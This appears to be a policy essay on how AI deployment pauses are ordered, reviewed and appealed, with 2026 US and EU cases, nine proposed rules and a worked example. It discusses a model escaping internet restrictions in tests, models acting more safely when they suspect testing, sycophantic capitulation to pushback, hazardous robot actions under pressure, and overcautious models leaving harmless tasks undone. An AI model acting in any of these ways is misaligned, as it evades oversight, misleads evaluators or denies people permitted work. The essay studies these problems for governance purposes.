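Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework by early August for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other partners, and the two sides could jointly choose who got it early. The executive order rules out using these provisions to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

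Before the framework existed, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. It had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company accepted the delay but objected to making such arrangements permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

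Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The framework is legally voluntary, as the government says, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it. A company that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models in an evening would probably feel obliged to comply with a request.

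Lutnick's letter was an order, so Legion LegalTech could ask a court to cancel it. OpenAI had agreed to a request for delay, so it had no decision to appeal. FirstEnergy similarly avoided a hearing in 2001 by negotiating before the NRC issued its shutdown order, but in that case the company wanted to keep running and the NRC gave way.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

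### Three other designs

The European Union, a US senator and the White House have each produced a different arrangement.

| Design | Status in early December 2026 | When the check happens | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic | Lifted | After release | The Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Mainly after release | The European Commission |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in the US Senate | Before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
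| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Through company controls and outside audits | The company |

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

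The Commission can also negotiate. If a company offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission may make that commitment binding through a formal decision. Anthropic's customers got no such decision. Companies can challenge binding decisions in the EU's courts, although a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision. It is less clear whether a company could challenge a request before the Commission had fined it for refusing.

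Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A refusal would come before customers depended on the model, so it would disrupt fewer people than the June order did. But a slow decision would also hold back the model, so companies would need a deadline for decisions as much as a way to appeal them. The company could also use the money it had already spent on training to press for approval, as Boeing could with its finished wings.

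The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on voluntary commitments from the companies that signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check against. An auditor might catch a problem that a company's staff missed or played down, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

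### Speed and the right to appeal

The best argument for Lutnick's order is that hacking tools spread quickly. If someone uses a jailbroken model to write an attack, switching the model off a month later will not undo the attack. Officials may also have secret intelligence that they cannot show to a company or discuss at an open hearing. A mistaken order is also fairly easy to reverse, because Anthropic runs its models on computers it can control remotely and restored Fable 5 within a day of the order's end.

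The hold also set back security work, since organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own systems lost it for at least two weeks. Similarly, the nearly hard stop in the Philadelphia hospital trial delayed drugs that patients needed.

An appeal was warranted because the officials may have been wrong about the jailbreak, and because it is hard to be sure of their motives. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in dispute. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that, given this history, it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. If the order was well founded, an independent review would have helped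 the government show it.

Few of the critics want to abolish the government's power to stop a model. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

An order can also take effect at once and still be reviewed quickly. Under aviation's timetable for emergency orders, a ruling on whether the controls should apply immediately would have been due by 19 June, a week before Lutnick first relaxed them. The reviewers would have needed to understand jailbreaks and see any secret evidence. CAISI has the technical expertise, but it reports to the Commerce Secretary.

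## A procedure for challenging a pause on AI deployment

In June 2026 Lutnick forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without saying what conditions would allow their return or giving the company a neutral reviewer. A company or regulator can set the conditions for ending a pause and choose a neutral reviewer before it pauses anything. Researchers have proposed parts of such a procedure for AI since 2023, and the cases from aviation, nuclear power and hospitals suggest how to supply the missing parts.

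### Proposals since 2023

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that AI companies test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, and other companies would stop work on similar models. The companies would resume only after someone had analysed the danger and added precautions. Alaga and Schuett considered one version especially promising, in which every company would hire the same auditor to run the tests and decide when work could resume.

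*Deployment Corrections* (2023) deals with models that people already use. A company can block certain users, limit how many requests each user makes, remove a feature, forbid a risky use or shut the model down. It should decide in advance what would trigger each step, and it can exempt customers such as emergency services. The strictest options include banning redeployment until the model passes an independent review.

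In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The essay called for the option to pause, which Anthropic expected to use if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) described this position less cautiously, reporting that the company was urging an industry-wide pause.

OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on model capability, each of which developers could exceed only after showing adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the check.

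### Nine rules

The table lists nine rules for pausing AI deployment and for challenging a pause. Some have appeared in AI proposals, and others are inferences from the earlier cases.

| Rule | Main case behind it | Origin for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is easy and restarting is harder | Challenger | Proposed in 2023 |
| Whoever pauses a model writes down the release conditions at the start | Davis-Besse | Proposed in 2026 |
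| An appeal needs new evidence | Reactor exceptions | Inference |
| The reviewer has no stake in the launch | Appeals to the NTSB | Proposed in 2023 |
| The pause stays in force during an appeal | FAA emergency orders | Inference |
| After a set number of reviews, the case goes to the board or an outside body | Airline repair deadlines | Inference |
| Exceptions expire | Airline crew hours | Exceptions proposed in 2023; expiry is an inference |
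| Someone logs every challenge | Watts Bar | Written reasons proposed in 2025; logging challenges is an inference |
| Nobody suffers for pausing, refusing or appealing | Watts Bar | Whistleblowing proposed in 2023; the rest is an inference |

**Stopping and restarting.** Suspicion should be enough to pause a model, as under OpenAI's rule that teams pause a run unless they can disprove a serious alert within 30 minutes. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the model should then pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed before it restarts. Otherwise a developer could adjust the model until it barely passed the original tests.

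**Release conditions.** The person who orders the pause should write down what evidence would end it and who will judge that evidence. A safety case would help because the developer would know which step in the argument to repair. If investigators later learn of another danger, the reviewer should be able to add a condition, but only with new evidence and a written reason. Alaga and Schuett say developers should allow for pauses in their plans and avoid promising release dates. This would reduce production pressure before a dispute begins.

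**New evidence.** Test results, a repair or proof of a mistake should count as new evidence. So should a new analysis of old data, since the pattern in NASA's O-ring damage was already in its flight records. A rival's launch isn't evidence about whether the paused model is dangerous. It may affect whether the pause does any good, but the board or outside body should decide that. The requirement for new evidence should apply only to requests to lift a pause. Anyone with a reason to think the danger is worse than believed should be able to raise that concern at any time.

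Anyone who reviews a challenge to a pause should not have a launch target, a bonus that depends on the release or shares in the company. That excludes the chief executive and probably many employees. The board or a regulator should appoint any outside auditor for a fixed term, so that the auditor is independent too.

The reviewer should have a short deadline for deciding the appeal, such as five working days. If the reviewer misses it, the pause should continue and the case should move up a level, so that neither side gains from delay. An employee who thinks the company is ending a pause too early should also be able to appeal, and that appeal should hold the release for up to five days. At the FAA, an engineer's appeal against an approval does not put the approval on hold.

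The limit on challenges should apply to each pause, not each applicant, or five teams could each challenge the same pause once. Informal requests should count too, because the shift manager at Watts Bar gave in to a colleague's arguments without any formal appeal.

**Exceptions.** An exception to the pause should name the users, the purpose and an end date. Someone other than the person who granted it should decide on any renewal, just as the FAA decides whether an airline can extend the same repair deadline again.

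Each log entry should include the request, the evidence, the answer and the reasons, and the board should see every entry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies document how they trade off risks and why. It cites research on the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

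A company's lawyers may object that keeping a log will help people sue the company. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records protect a careful developer, because US courts can consider what was reasonable as well as what was usual. In 1932, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although such boats commonly went without one. But a log that shows managers overruling a correct warning would hurt the company in court, so some companies will keep a log only if the law requires it.

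The ban on retaliation should cover paid leave, reassignment and lost bonuses, since the judges in the TVA case held that the nuclear rule did not cover paid leave. Alaga and Schuett suggest a whistleblowing programme that would let staff tell an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator if their company had skipped its tests.

### Four challenges in ten days

Suppose a company is about to release a model when testers find that it got around its internet restrictions in two of 200 trials. The head of testing pauses the release and writes down two conditions for lifting the pause. Engineers must close the route the model used, and a separate team must then run 1,000 new trials in which the model never gets around the restrictions.

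The number of trials matters. If the repair failed and the model still escaped 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no escape in 100 trials would be

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

With 1,000 trials, it would be about 1 in 23,000.

The company must also decide how many reviews to allow. If each review has a 5% chance of wrongly lifting a justified pause, the formula for repeated requests, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives a total risk of 9.75% after two independent reviews, 14% after three and 19% after four. If the company will accept a total risk of 10% from its ordinary reviewer, it can allow at most two reviews.

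| Day | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The sales team wants to launch because a rival is about to | No evidence about the danger, so the request goes into the log without a review |
| 4 | Engineers submit their repair and 100 clean trials | First review: the pause stays, because a failed repair could easily pass 100 trials |
| 7 | The product team wants to supply 20 customers for two weeks, with internet access switched off | Second review: the pause stays, because nobody has tested whether customers could switch it back on |
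| 10 | Engineers submit 600 clean trials and ask to skip the other 400 | The limit applies, so the case goes to an outside body |

The fourth request is reasonable. A model that still escaped in 1% of trials would complete 600 trials without an escape only about once in 400 attempts. But a model that escaped in 0.3% of trials would complete 600 without an escape 16% of the time, and 1,000 without an escape 5% of the time. The outside body decides to wait for the remaining trials, which take three more days, and there are no escapes. The company releases the model on day 13.

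The limit does not keep the total risk below 10%, because the outside body can also make mistakes. If it wrongly lifts 2% of justified pauses, the total risk is 1 − 0.95² × 0.98, or 11.6%. To stay under 10%, the company would have to pass the case to the outside body after one review, which would make the total 6.9%.

These error rates are invented, so a real company would have to measure its own. It could give reviewers mock appeals for which it knows the right answer. It would need many, because a reviewer who got 20 out of 20 right could still have an error rate of up to 14%.

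### The cost of a mistaken pause

Suppose instead that the two escapes came from a fault in the test software and the model was safe. If each day of delay costs the company $2 million, the 13 days cost $26 million and prevent no harm. The appeals might not have ended the pause, because if each review wrongly upholds 30% of false alarms, two reviews still leave 9% of them in place. The release conditions limit the loss, since passing the 1,000 trials ends the pause even if every appeal fails.

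On day 0 the company does not know whether the alarm is false. Suppose it puts the chance of a real danger at 10% and expects the trials to reveal any danger that exists. Waiting, which costs $26 million, is then worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model would do more than $260 million of damage ($26 million / 0.1). Even if waiting is the right policy, the sales team will remember that nine out of ten such pauses turned out to be unnecessary.

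*Deployment Corrections* warns that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries. The danger grows as customers depend more on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. A limit on appeals is therefore easier to justify before a release than after one. When a company withdraws a model that hospitals already use, it needs faster rulings on appeals and exceptions ready on the first day.

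Some people may also want a pause for the wrong reasons. Alaga and Schuett point out that a company that has fallen behind might try to trigger a shared pause to catch up. A reviewer should therefore check the evidence for a pause as carefully as the evidence for lifting it.

### No agreed limits and few accidents

The NRC could compare the risk at Davis-Besse with a numerical guideline, even though it then accepted a risk above that guideline. AI has no agreed equivalent. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argue that nobody can judge an AI system safe until society has decided "How safe is safe enough?" They write mainly about military AI, but a reviewer deciding on a commercial release has the same problem.

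They contrast AI with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate a risk and let others decide whether it was acceptable. AI companies now largely do both. In the example, the head of testing chose 1,000 trials, which can rule out an escape rate above about 0.3%, but no public body had decided that 0.3% was low enough. An independent reviewer would have to accept that figure or make up another.

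AI also has a short accident record. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI standards, recalls that NASA's managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated it at 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68. The shuttle's design stayed much the same across those missions, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, so a safe year with one model is weaker evidence about the next.

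Tests can make up for some of the missing experience, but a model may behave better when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six AI models on household and laboratory tasks with a hidden hazard. Where the models' reasoning was visible in the hazardous tasks, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of episodes where they controlled a robot step by step. The three open models acted unsafely less often when they were suspicious. Even a thousand trials without an unsafe action may therefore be weaker evidence that a model will be safe in deployment than they appear.

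### Competitors who keep going

An airline crew that abandons a landing to try again loses a few minutes, while an AI company that pauses may lose customers to a rival that does not. The company also cannot easily check whether the rival has stopped. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, but no company did so.

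At a staff meeting in September 2026, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But US competition law treats most agreements between rivals to limit output as illegal, whatever their purpose. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this rule to the four versions of coordinated pausing.

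| Version | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses voluntarily | Each company | Little |
| Companies sign an agreement to pause | The companies together | High |
| Companies separately hire the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still present |
| A law requires the pause | A regulator | Largely none |

A firm promise, a duty to notify rivals and a penalty for cheating would make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Felstead doubts that companies could defend the pause by arguing that it protects the public, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding on safety grounds.

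A company can adopt the nine rules for its own pauses without making an agreement with competitors, so the antitrust risk is small. But the rules only make a pause harder to lift for bad reasons. They don't make rivals pause, and a company that expects to lose by pausing may set its threshold for a pause so high that the procedure never starts.

### AI systems that write appeals

In the other industries, appeals took people time to prepare, which discouraged frivolous ones. An AI system can produce a plausible new analysis every few minutes, so a rule that admits any new analysis could overwhelm the reviewer, much as useless warnings overwhelm doctors. A named employee should therefore have to sign each appeal, and another team should be able to reproduce the evidence.

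AI-written arguments may also be unusually likely to mislead AI reviewers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that misleading justifications written by a model lowered models' accuracy by 34% in relative terms, compared with 11% and 7% for two simpler kinds of wrong suggestion. Tone can matter too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tried eleven wordings of a challenge, from "Are you sure?" to a demand for immediate correction, and found that models agreed more when the wording was aggressive.

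### Would an AI reviewer hold firm?

Language models often give up correct answers when someone challenges them without evidence. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user pressed a false claim. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they had been shown to be able to answer, and found that wrong opinions changed more of their answers when stated over several rounds than in a single round.

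Researchers disagree about whether such challenges also correct mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned right answers for wrong ones about 42% and 43% of the time, but corrected wrong ones only 12.5% and 14% of the time.

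Lee (2026) got a more favourable result in *Room to Reconsider* by letting models write longer replies. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When one model had to reply within 96 tokens, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

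Lee derives a simple rule from this. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it repairs. A challenge raises accuracy if (1 − a)c is greater than ak, which means that

a < c / (c + k)

For this model the threshold is 43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%. If its first answers were right more often than that, and the other two rates stayed the same, the challenge would lower its accuracy. But the rates change with the questions. On an easier set the same model was right 86% of the time and still gained 3.9 points, because it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers.

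The rule also applies to pauses, with *a* as the share of pauses that are justified. But it counts wrongly releasing a model and wrongly holding it back as equally harmful. If wrongly releasing it does more harm, an empty challenge is worthwhile only when fewer of the pauses are justified.

These studies mostly used quiz questions, and several used small or older models. Alt's experiment tests a situation closer to a safety stop and includes current models. An operator asked the model to do something that sounded ordinary but was hazardous, such as putting a sample in the fridge when the sample was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for other supplies. If the model refused, the operator pushed back up to three times, first offering reassurance, then claiming authority and finally repeating the request, without adding any information about the hazard.

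When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled a robot step by step, it took the dangerous action immediately in two of 220 episodes, but it gave way to pushback in 54 of the other 218, or 25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never gave way in 1,131 episodes with pushback across all settings. They were also overcautious, leaving 20% and 28% of harmless robot tasks unfinished, respectively. If they reviewed pauses, they might resist pressure but also keep too many pauses in place after false alarms.

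In 74% of the episodes in which a model gave way, it did so at the first reassurance. Limiting appeals to two or three would not help much with a reviewer like that. Preventing empty appeals from reaching the reviewer would be safer. Alt suggests that robots need rules for what an override must contain, such as an explicit acknowledgement of the specific hazard, and the same requirement would suit an appeal against a pause.

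The company should also count every run of an AI reviewer, because it can resubmit the same appeal to the same model in seconds and may get a different answer. Even with a 5% error rate, 20 independent runs would probably produce at least one wrong "yes". If the company instead uses several copies of one model as a panel, they may all make the same mistake because they share blind spots. For now, AI systems are better suited to checking the evidence, for example by rerunning the 1,000 trials. A person without a stake in the launch should decide whether to end the pause.
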